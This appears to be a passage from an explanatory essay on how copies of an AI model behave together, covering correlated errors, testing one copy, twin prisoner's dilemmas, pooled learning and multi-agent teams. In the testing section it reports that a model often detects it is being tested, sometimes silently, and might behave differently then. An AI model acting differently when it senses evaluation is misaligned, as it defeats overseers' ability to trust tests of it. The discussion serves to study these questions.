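If the opinions of n copies have a correlation of r with one another, their average varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. When r is 0.3, 100 copies are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, so even a million copies would be equivalent to about 3.3 judges.

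Two populations of copies with the same correlation can fail in different ways. Suppose the copies all give the same answer on 30% of claims and err independently on the rest, which makes r equal to 0.3. Then all 100 copies err together on about three claims in a thousand, and voting can't correct those errors. Suppose instead that the copies never err on ordinary claims, but about 3% of claims are hard, and each copy has a 31% chance of getting a hard one wrong. The correlation is again 0.3, but a majority vote corrects almost every error, because about 69 of the 100 copies get a hard claim right. An insurer that relies on voting therefore needs to know how often most of the copies are wrong at once, as well as the correlation.

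Correlation between copies can also help. Suppose a process fails if any of 100 copies errs, and each copy errs 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the process succeeds 37% of the time. If the copies all give the same answer on 30% of claims, it succeeds 55% of the time, because the errors fall on fewer claims.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this formula to measure how many independent judges nine models from seven developers amounted to. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models amounted to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51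 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. The majority vote of simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. Some of this gap may not reflect real mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and a model marked wrong might have chosen a reasonable minority reading. But the same calculation for human annotators gave the equivalent of 5.8 independent judges, so the models were more alike than people were on the same material.

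Those nine models were all different. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, compares models from the same family with models from different ones. Across 21 judge configurations, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. With a correlation of 0.53, any number of judges, however large, is worth less than two independent ones. The full panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges, yet it did better than any single member, so even a little independence can be useful. Exact copies with the same prompt would probably make more correlated errors than members of a family, which can differ in their weights or prompts.

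Multiple-choice tests show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

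Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more. So did pairs of accurate models, even if different companies had built them. In a market with only a few leading models, customers who switch to a rival may therefore get many of the same errors. Part of the pattern may come from the tests, though, because the questions that the best models still miss may include some with a faulty answer key or an especially tempting wrong option.

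Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings were random and unrelated, the share would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all 20 firms used one model that always produced the same ranking, it would be 75%. Some of these applicants may be unsuitable for the job, but no firm would interview a suitable applicant whom the shared model wrongly ranked below the top quarter.

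### How alike the answers are when none is correct

Errors are easy to compare because the test has an answer key. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike models are on requests with many acceptable answers, such as for a slogan or a metaphor. The researchers took 100 such requests from real users and had each of 25 models answer each one 50 times. A separate program converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then scored the similarity between vectors, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

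When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen wrote the same one word for word.

These scores are hard to interpret because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study had people answer the same requests, so we don't know how the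 remaining similarity compares with that between people's answers.

They also disputed the best-known example in the original study, in which metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, 13.6% compared it to a weaver, and the rest made many rarer comparisons. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. This corrects the original study's description more than its conclusion, since four in five answers still used the same image.

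Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, provide the missing human comparison for a simpler kind of question. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name any city, colour, disease or other item from a list of 12 categories. They then calculated how often two people, or two independent instances of one model, gave the same answer. Other participants had to try to match an unseen partner, or to avoid matching one:

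| Instruction | Two people agree | Two instances of one model agree |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

Instances of the same model agreed about four times as often as people did when neither had a reason to match. Two different models agreed 36% of the time. Copies are therefore good at settling on the same option without communicating, but they do badly when they need to choose different ones. If a port closes and 500 firms ask copies of one model for an alternative, many of the firms may send their ships to the same place.

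### How sampling, prompts and memory make copies diverge

Random sampling can make copies with the same weights and the same prompt choose differently. Suppose a model asked to name a city says Paris 70% of the time, Tokyo 20% and Lagos 10%. Two instances agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%. Agreement falls if the operator raises the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Ballestero and colleagues found that raising the temperature helped models that were supposed to give different answers and hurt models that were supposed to match. Even at extreme settings, the models were worse than people at giving different answers.

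In this example, someone who didn't know the three percentages would learn a lot about the second instance's answer from hearing the first answer "Paris". If they already knew the percentages, they would learn nothing about it, because the program draws each answer separately. The correlation between copies comes from the tendencies they share, so one copy's behaviour is most informative to an observer who doesn't yet know those tendencies.

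Changing the prompt can make copies' answers vary more than random sampling does. Ballestero and colleagues reduced agreement by giving instances different personas, based on the characteristics of their human participants. Models were also better at giving different answers when told to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, but 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues think the method doesn't increase variety, and they got more varied answers by changing the prompt.

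Copies behave less alike as their memories diverge. Suppose two purchasing agents start from the same state, and only one of them records that a supplier delivered late. They may then place the same order with different firms. If someone copies that record to the other agent, or deletes it from the first, their choices should become similar again. People who have had different careers can't be made similar again in this way.

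One copy's behaviour predicts another's better when it comes from the model they share than when it comes from the notes each copy keeps. For example, a gap in the model's knowledge of tax law will appear in every copy, whatever its notes contain, while a choice between two suppliers may depend almost entirely on the notes.

### Testing one copy to learn about the others

The similarity that weakens a vote among copies also makes testing one of them more valuable. An employer that tests one accountant thoroughly learns little about the next one it hires, but the results of testing one copy of a model apply to every copy with the same weights, prompt and software, including copies not yet started. If the employer tests one copy on 3,000 randomly chosen claims and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the model's rate of serious errors on such claims is below one in a thousand.

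An owner can also restart a copy from the moment before a decision and change only one thing. Suppose an agent rejected a claim, and the insurer suspects that the claimant's name influenced the decision. The insurer can run the decision 200 times with the original name and 200 times with another, restoring the saved state before each run. If the agent rejects the claim 60 times under the first name and 20 times under the second, the name almost certainly matters. This test would not work as well on a human clerk, who would remember the claim on the second reading.

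A few tests can already predict a fair amount of a model's behaviour. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in games of cooperation and competition (*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*). After five to ten calibration scenarios, their method explained, on average, about half of the variation in how a model behaved in new scenarios.

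The main limit is that the test inputs may differ from those the copies receive in use. If all 3,000 test claims were typed in English, the result is weak evidence of how the copies will handle a photograph of a handwritten claim in Portuguese. Even on claims of the tested kind, copies that handle a million claims a day would make nearly 1,000 serious errors a day at an error rate just below one in a thousand. An owner can make the test inputs more like those in use by replaying recent real claims, but this doesn't work when a different reply from the agent would have changed what the customer said next.

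A difference in memory or software can also make a test misleading. An agent that has spent three days on a project may behave differently from the fresh instance that passed the test, so its owner should copy the running agent and test that copy too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has added safeguards that pass many cyber security requests to an older model, so a cyber security test of Mythos 5 would give the wrong impression of Fable 5. The document also reports that the model often shows signs of detecting that it is being tested, sometimes without mentioning it. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, repeating the test on more copies won't reveal the difference.

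### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Copies that behave alike can still want different outcomes. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sketch a proof that cloning an agent can put the clones in an adversarial situation. For example, two rival shops might each use a copy of the same model to set prices, with each copy working only for its own shop. Each can hold its price, which counts as cooperating, or undercut the other, which counts as defecting. These are the points that one copy earns for its shop:

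| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This copy defects | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The copies choose at the same time and can't communicate.

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. Since they will all reach the same answer, each should pick the one that is best if they all pick it. He called this superrationality. Evidential decision theory gives a similar result, because an agent following it chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

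Let m be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice as this one, whichever choice this one makes. Cooperating then earns 3m points on average, since a cooperator earns nothing if the other copy defects. Defecting earns 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m), or 5 − 4m. Cooperating is better when 3m > 5 − 4m, or when m exceeds 5/7 (about 71%). If m is 0.9, a cooperator can expect 2.7 points and a defector 1.4.

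In causal decision theory, the value of an action depends only on what it causes. This copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so the chance that the other cooperates, q, is the same either way. Cooperating earns 3q points on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q points, however alike the copies are.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains a thousand dollars, and a closed box contains a million dollars only if a reliable predictor expected you to take the closed box alone. You can take the closed box or both boxes. When you face the prisoner's dilemma with a copy of yourself, the copy's choice corresponds to the prediction, because it is closely linked to your choice but you can't affect it. Lewis favoured the causal answer to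 each problem, which is to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

The best evidential reply is that the causal argument depends on outcomes that hardly ever happen. If the copies are perfect, neither will ever earn 5 or 0. Each will earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

A causal reasoner can agree that cooperators end up with more points and still defect. On this view, cooperators do well because they face cooperative opponents, and each would have earned two more points by defecting against the same opponent. Before the game, a causal reasoner would want both copies trained to cooperate, since the training would cause both choices, but by the time a copy is choosing, it can no longer change how either was trained.

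A third view, functional decision theory, treats the choice as the output of a calculation that both copies are running. An agent that follows this theory picks the output that would be best if the calculation produced it everywhere it runs, so the agent cooperates with an exact copy.

The evidential argument depends on how much one agent's choice changes the odds of the other's, not on how often their choices match. Suppose two agents each defect 95% of the time, and one agent's choice carries no information about the other's. They will match about 90% of the time, which is well above 5/7. But if one of them cooperates, the other still defects with 95% probability, so cooperating earns only 0.15 points on average, against 1.2 for defecting. Even if two models gave the same answers on 90% of past questions, that doesn't establish how much one model's choice changes the odds of the other's.

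The dilemma also depends on the copies working for different people. Mutual cooperation earns a total of 6 points, a mismatch 5 and mutual defection 2, so an owner who runs both copies and wants the largest total can tell both to cooperate. This is the right choice under every theory of rational choice.

### When players can read each other's code

Software agents have another way out of the dilemma, because one program can read another. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move. Both shops could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

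Both programs find a match, so both shops earn 3 points. If one shop switches to a program that always defects, the other shop's program detects the difference and defects too, so the shop that switched earns 1 point instead of 3. Neither shop gains by switching. Even a causal reasoner would submit the cooperative program, because submitting a different one would change what the other shop's program does.

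The rule is fragile because a stray space in one program would make both defect. For language models, comparing the weight files wouldn't be enough, because one shop could have used the prompt to tell its copy to cheat. The comparison would have to cover the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software, and few companies would show all of that to a competitor.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that much less information can be enough for cooperation. In its version, each player sees only a number measuring how different the two players' policies are. In one example, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no larger than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. A player gets 3 points if the other cooperates, plus 1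 point for defecting.

If both players set the threshold at 1, they always cooperate and earn 3 points each. Suppose the first player lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can defect occasionally. The gap is now 0.1, so the first player defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2 points on average. But the other player sees a larger difference and defects 10% of the time, which costs the first player 0.3 points. The first player ends up with 2.9 points, so neither player has a reason to change its threshold.

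With the right measure of how much they differ, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Reading each other's full code allows the same range of outcomes. Learning to cooperate is harder. Two randomly initialised neural networks generally ended up defecting when each adapted to the other. Networks that had first practised cooperating with copies and defecting against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

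The theory requires a number that accurately reflects how the two policies will make this decision, but it includes no method for obtaining one.

### What language models do against copies

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that another player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100%, and then had each model play a single prisoner's dilemma with that player. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

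Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. If a model treats the percentage as the chance that both players make the same choice, the evidential calculation for these payoffs favours cooperation above 75%, so the models switched at roughly the right point. Their written reasoning was mostly about maximising their own points, and hardly ever about the welfare of both players. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning included something like Hofstadter's argument.

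The other three behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, even at 100% similarity, and tended to give the causal argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating as similarity approached 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between never and always cooperating is clear.

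The models were much less careful about where the similarity score came from. When the prompt said it was based on coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest opponent could exploit this by announcing a high similarity score and then defecting.

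Scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues scored pairs of models by how often they gave the same answers to moral or personality questions, the pairs achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the scores were based on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, the models almost always defected because their answers differed so much. Neither kind of question directly shows how a model will play a prisoner's dilemma. Models from different developers and generations also differ in how they cooperate, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

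Za and colleagues found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy, so they don't seem to favour copies out of loyalty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory that fits this result. It describes agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, and use what they know about themselves to predict others. When such an agent considers an action, that can be evidence about what similar agents will do, whether or not they are copies.

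Training can change how a model reasons about copies. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played dilemmas against itself in groups of 16 runs, and each run was scored by its average result against the other 15. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. If eight runs cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though a group that always cooperates scores higher than one that always defects.

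After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. It also answered that cooperating with a twin is irrational in 18 of 20 trials, compared with none before training. Leading models currently tend to favour functional decision theory instead. According to the same post, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it in all 100 trials.

The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to see, and they think a developer is very unlikely to train a commercial model on exactly these games. But developers may well train models in other settings where several instances compete, and score each instance against the rest. The effect depends on the scoring rule. If the researchers had scored each run against a twin that made the same choice, cooperating would have earned 1 point and defecting 0, so the training would have reinforced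 cooperation.

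## How well copies learn and work together

When the researchers trained Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas, all 16 runs in a group contributed to one update of one set of weights. Every later copy therefore started with what the whole group had learned, which people can't do.

### Pooling what copies learn

Like the replicas in a training run, copies with the same weights can study different data and combine the changes to their weights, which Hinton describes doing by averaging. If 1,000 copies each read a different set of 1,000 court judgments, every copy learns from a million judgments in the time it takes to read a thousand. In the abstract of his 2023 lecture for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Hinton gave this as one reason to expect digital AI to become much more intelligent than people.

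People mostly have to share what they know through language, which is slow. Someone talking at 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, the upper limit given earlier, that is about 56 bits a second. One update to the 200-gigabyte model from earlier is as big as the model, so the speaker would need about 900 years to recite it, while a fast link could send it in minutes. This comparison understates how much speech can convey, because much of the update is redundant and a listener can learn a lot from one well-chosen sentence. But the update also includes skills that nobody could put into words.

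Averaging also weakens rare lessons. If only one of the 1,000 copies reads a court ruling on salvage at sea, the average includes only a thousandth of the change that copy would have made. The copies could add their changes instead, but then a lesson they had all learned would be applied a thousand times. Pooling therefore works better for patterns that appear in many copies' data than for something that happened once to one copy.

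### Why copies at work mostly don't pool their learning

The copies that serve customers normally have fixed weights, so they learn on the job by writing things down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Each agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts it can reuse. Nobody trained the weights on the test games, yet the best entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. Other copies could use such files, but each would have to read them and fit them into its context.

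Developers have several reasons not to update the weights directly from customers' sessions. Training on them would take extra compute. A conversation often doesn't reveal whether the answer was right, since a customer who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. An update could carry one customer's secrets into another customer's answers, and a malicious user could try to teach every copy something false. Developers would also have to test the model again after each update.

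So developers usually collect records of past work, select the useful ones and train a later version on them. Frieder's system includes a recorder that saves the agents' exact tokens for this purpose. This lets copies pool their experience, but only once the later version is ready.

### Why separately trained copies are hard to merge

An owner might instead let 1,000 copies update their own weights for a year and then average the weights. This tends to go wrong because the effect of one weight depends on the others.

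Merging copies by averaging their weights works when their changes are small and gets worse as the copies drift apart, which is why replicas in training combine their changes so often. Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1, and it multiplies its input by *a* × *b*. Two copies learn to triple the input, one by raising *a* to 3 and the other by raising *b* to 3. Both copies are correct, but averaging them makes both weights 2, so the merged model multiplies by 4. If the copies had only learned to multiply by 1.02, both averaged weights would be 1.01 and the merged model would multiply by 1.0201, which is almost exactly right.

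Copies can also learn things that conflict. One that handles British insurance claims learns to read 3/4 as 3 April, while one that handles American claims learns to read it as March 4. Averaging their weights may produce a model that reads such dates unreliably in both settings. Training one model on both sets of records would let it learn when each reading applies, but this requires a new training run and is possible only if someone kept the records.

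Patel is more hopeful in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A central model would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned through written summaries, internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Copies would also pass internal representations to one another, leaving "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." Written summaries already work. Exact copies might well be able to exchange internal states too, because the same numbers represent the same thing in each, but this is harder once the copies have specialised. Patel also mentions a reason to keep using words, since having to compress a finding into a short message forces the sender to work out what matters.

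### How much faster many copies can finish one job

Even copies that share everything they know can't finish a job sooner if its steps have to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which Amdahl published in 1967 and Sotala applies to digital minds, gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* workers, and the rest can't be split at all, the job gets done faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

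Take a job that would occupy one copy for 100 hours, of which 95 can be split:

| Copies | Hours to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.01 | just under 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0001 | just under 20 |

Adding more copies doesn't shorten the five hours of work that can't be split. Running the copies faster would, and so might using a cleverer model that could skip some of the steps. The formula also overstates the speedup, because it leaves out the time needed to divide the work and put it back together.

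Sotala also reports Gustafson's 1988 reply that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. As a problem grows, the part that can be split is mainly what grows. If 100 copies spend 5 hours on the steps that can't be split and 95 hours working in parallel, they do 9,505 hours of work in 100 hours, about 95 times what one copy would do.

Separate jobs, such as the 10,000 tax returns mentioned earlier, have hardly any such limit. A million copies could therefore do nearly a million times as much work as one copy if they have a million separate jobs, but only 20 times as much if they all work on a single job.

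### Experiments with a fixed budget

Amdahl's law doesn't determine how much of a real job can be split or how much extra work coordination adds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this for teams of language model agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

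They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together without checking them. A centralised team had a coordinator that divided the work and reviewed the results. The agents in a decentralised team debated with one another, and a hybrid team combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The table shows the change in average score compared with a single agent:

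| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

For financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 for one agent to 0.631 for a centralised team. The single agent had to look through news and company filings in turn, and didn't get far into any of them. The agents in a team could each study one kind of source.

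Teams of agents wasted effort on the Minecraft tasks because there was nothing to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting agent was needed, and the agents' messages to each other used up steps that the team could have spent on the task.

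Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already scored above about 45%. This makes sense with a fixed budget, because a capable agent has less to gain from help and still uses steps on coordination. The software and command-line results are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicted the best team structure for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it.

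Extra agents can use many more tokens when nobody fixes the budget. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its multi-agent system used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a single agent with a library of written skills can do about as well as a team of specialists while using far fewer tokens. But once the library passes a certain size, the agent starts choosing the wrong skill, especially when several skills look alike.

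### Experiments in which copies share discoveries

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) got much better results from teams by giving each agent its own full budget. The agents were identical, had no assigned roles or coordinator, and logged their findings, failures and scores in a shared folder.

Copies tend to all try the same thing, so the rules discouraged this. Each agent had to claim a numbered slot and declare an approach that differed from those already claimed. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then was supposed to keep some variation of its own.

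On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents working together won 8.0% of the time. Five agents playing separately, with only the best result counted, won 2.2% of the time, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. In one game, the team of five won 65% of the time, while none of 64 single agents won. But the benefit was very uneven. The team won only four of the games even once, and on seven of the 25 it typically made less progress than the best of five separate agents.

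The team used nearly twice as many tokens as the five separate agents, so Park and colleagues also compared a team and a single agent with equal budgets on two of the games. On the game that no single agent had won, they gave one agent five times its normal allowance of moves. It got past some levels in at most 10% of attempts and never came close to the team's 65%. But when they divided one agent's allowance among five, the team did worse than the single agent on both games, which fits what Kim and colleagues found when they divided a fixed budget. Teams were already known to do well on these two games, so the team's advantage over an agent with extra moves may not hold on the others.

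In another test, the agents wrote programs to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues compared 20 teams of three with 60 single agents, which gave both groups the same total working time. The best team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best single agent and 0.894 for the previous record.

According to the logs, one agent on the winning team suggested placing each tile where it would touch as many others as possible, but its own program was too slow to benefit. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code, and extended it to try every rotation of each tile. A third added a bonus for touching the walls of the rectangle. The three agents had started with the same abilities, but they could contribute different ideas because each had by then tried different things.

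Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also worked as a team for 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes while keeping 99.4% accuracy. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human entry was 2,461. The team was behind for about the first hour because it had to coordinate before it had anything worth sharing.

All three of these tasks let an agent check whether an idea had worked. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that gives less reliable feedback on unfinished work, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Without a good test, agents may abandon a better solution for a worse one that another agent recommends.

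Given equal compute, teams of agents have beaten a single agent on research that can be split up by source and on some long searches where every improvement is easy to measure. They have done worse on short tasks whose steps depend on one another. Most of these teams had five members or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of how a million copies would perform together.

### Firms staffed by copies

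Wei Dai's 2019 forum post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* makes the best-known case for very large organisations of copies. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, and they avoid the double markup that arises when one monopoly supplies another.

For example, suppose a part costs $2 to make, a second firm turns it into a finished product at no further cost, and customers buy 10 − P units at a price of P dollars. The part maker earns most by charging the second firm $6. The second firm then earns most by charging customers $8, and the two firms sell two units for a combined profit of $12. If the firms merged, they would charge $6, sell four units and earn $16, so customers and owners would both gain.

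Human firms nonetheless stop growing at some point, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from people wanting different things. A manager hides bad news to protect a bonus, and a department asks for twice the budget it needs because it expects to get half. The firm then pays other people to check on both. Dai argued that if every worker were an AI trying to do what the chief executive wants, nearly all such costs inside the firm would disappear. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy, and thought some countries might nationalise their industries to get this advantage. An earlier post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggested that AIs with different goals might also cooperate easily by merging their goals into one.

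Patel's essay also describes how a firm could use copies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself and has to rely on filtered reports. An AI in his position could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which could review every code change and handle every negotiation in line with one strategy. If a team of eight engineers and a manager worked unusually well together, the firm could also make a thousand copies of the whole team and assign them to a thousand projects.

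Patel draws on Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because some transactions are cheaper inside a firm than on the market. If copying makes internal transactions much cheaper, firms should grow. A successful company made of software could also copy itself, staff and habits included, which a human company can't do.

Patel doesn't conclude that one firm would take over everything. A firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and profits and losses reveal this. A firm that supplied the whole economy would have no competitors to show it what it was doing badly. The firm and its shareholders would also still have conflicts of interest, and the shareholders would know no more than they do now, while the AIs running the firm would know almost everything about it.

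### What coordination still costs

Dai's argument is about the costs of differing values, and it depends on the copies sharing the chief executive's aims. Even copies that share those aims will know different things.

With 10,000 copies, there are about 50 million pairs that might need to talk. If each copy wrote one 500-token report a day, a copy that read them all would process five million tokens, and all the copies doing so would process 50 billion. The usual remedy is a hierarchy. A hundred managers could each read 100 reports and write a 500-token summary for the chief executive, who would then read 50,000 tokens, or 1% of what the workers wrote, and may miss something important in the other 99%. An AI chief executive could open any of the original reports or start more copies to read them, which is an advantage over a human chief executive such as Sundar Pichai, but those copies would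 also have to summarise what they found.

A coordinator also has to know which worker can do what. In a case described in *MonoScale* (2026), a team of ten agents had to check a detail in a scientific paper. The answer was in a picture, and one agent could read pictures, but the coordinator sent the job to an agent that searched text. The team succeeded once the coordinator had a record of what each agent had done well.

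Someone also has to check the work. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Their measure was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that reviewed results. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents, so these figures don't show how many more final answers were wrong. A program with good tests is easy to check, but to check a business strategy properly, a reviewer may have to repeat most of the analysis. Copies also share blind spots, so a second copy may miss the same error.

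Copies with the same weights can receive conflicting instructions. If a shop tells its purchasing agent to keep stock low and its sales agent never to run out, the two will work against each other, even if both serve the owner faithfully. The owner could tell both to maximise the shop's profit, but the purchasing agent would still see only the warehouse bills, and the sales agent only the disappointed customers. They would have to exchange that information before they could agree on how much to order.

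### Whether more agents add intelligence or only speed

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that a huge number of agents would add much less than many forecasts assume. He reads the experiments as showing that extra agents help people solve many problems faster, but that the gain shrinks very quickly on harder problems and may disappear. He finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He says he would like more experimental data and will revise his view as it appears.

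One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. But AI experiments need chips to run on, and more agents don't supply those. The agents may also have made each experiment better, or done work that nobody counts as an experiment.

A result on computer security is closer to what Naam describes. Park and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic in which agents that coordinated found more vulnerabilities than agents that didn't, but also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the areas that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability found.

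The most famous result from a large group of agents came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that, under the equations for fluid flow, a smooth flow can develop a singularity within a finite time, which had been an open question for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in the proof-checking language Lean.

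This shows that a large group of agents can take part in a major breakthrough, which counts against the more pessimistic half of Naam's argument. We can't tell from it how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI was also using an unreleased model that it described as a "step change" in performance. A group of 100 agents might have found the proof a little later.

The company also had earlier work to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result is controversial. According to Willison, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, and had a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their work had reached it. He also says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had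 been trained on their sessions with OpenAI's coding tool. If ideas from those sessions reached the model, the agents had less to discover.

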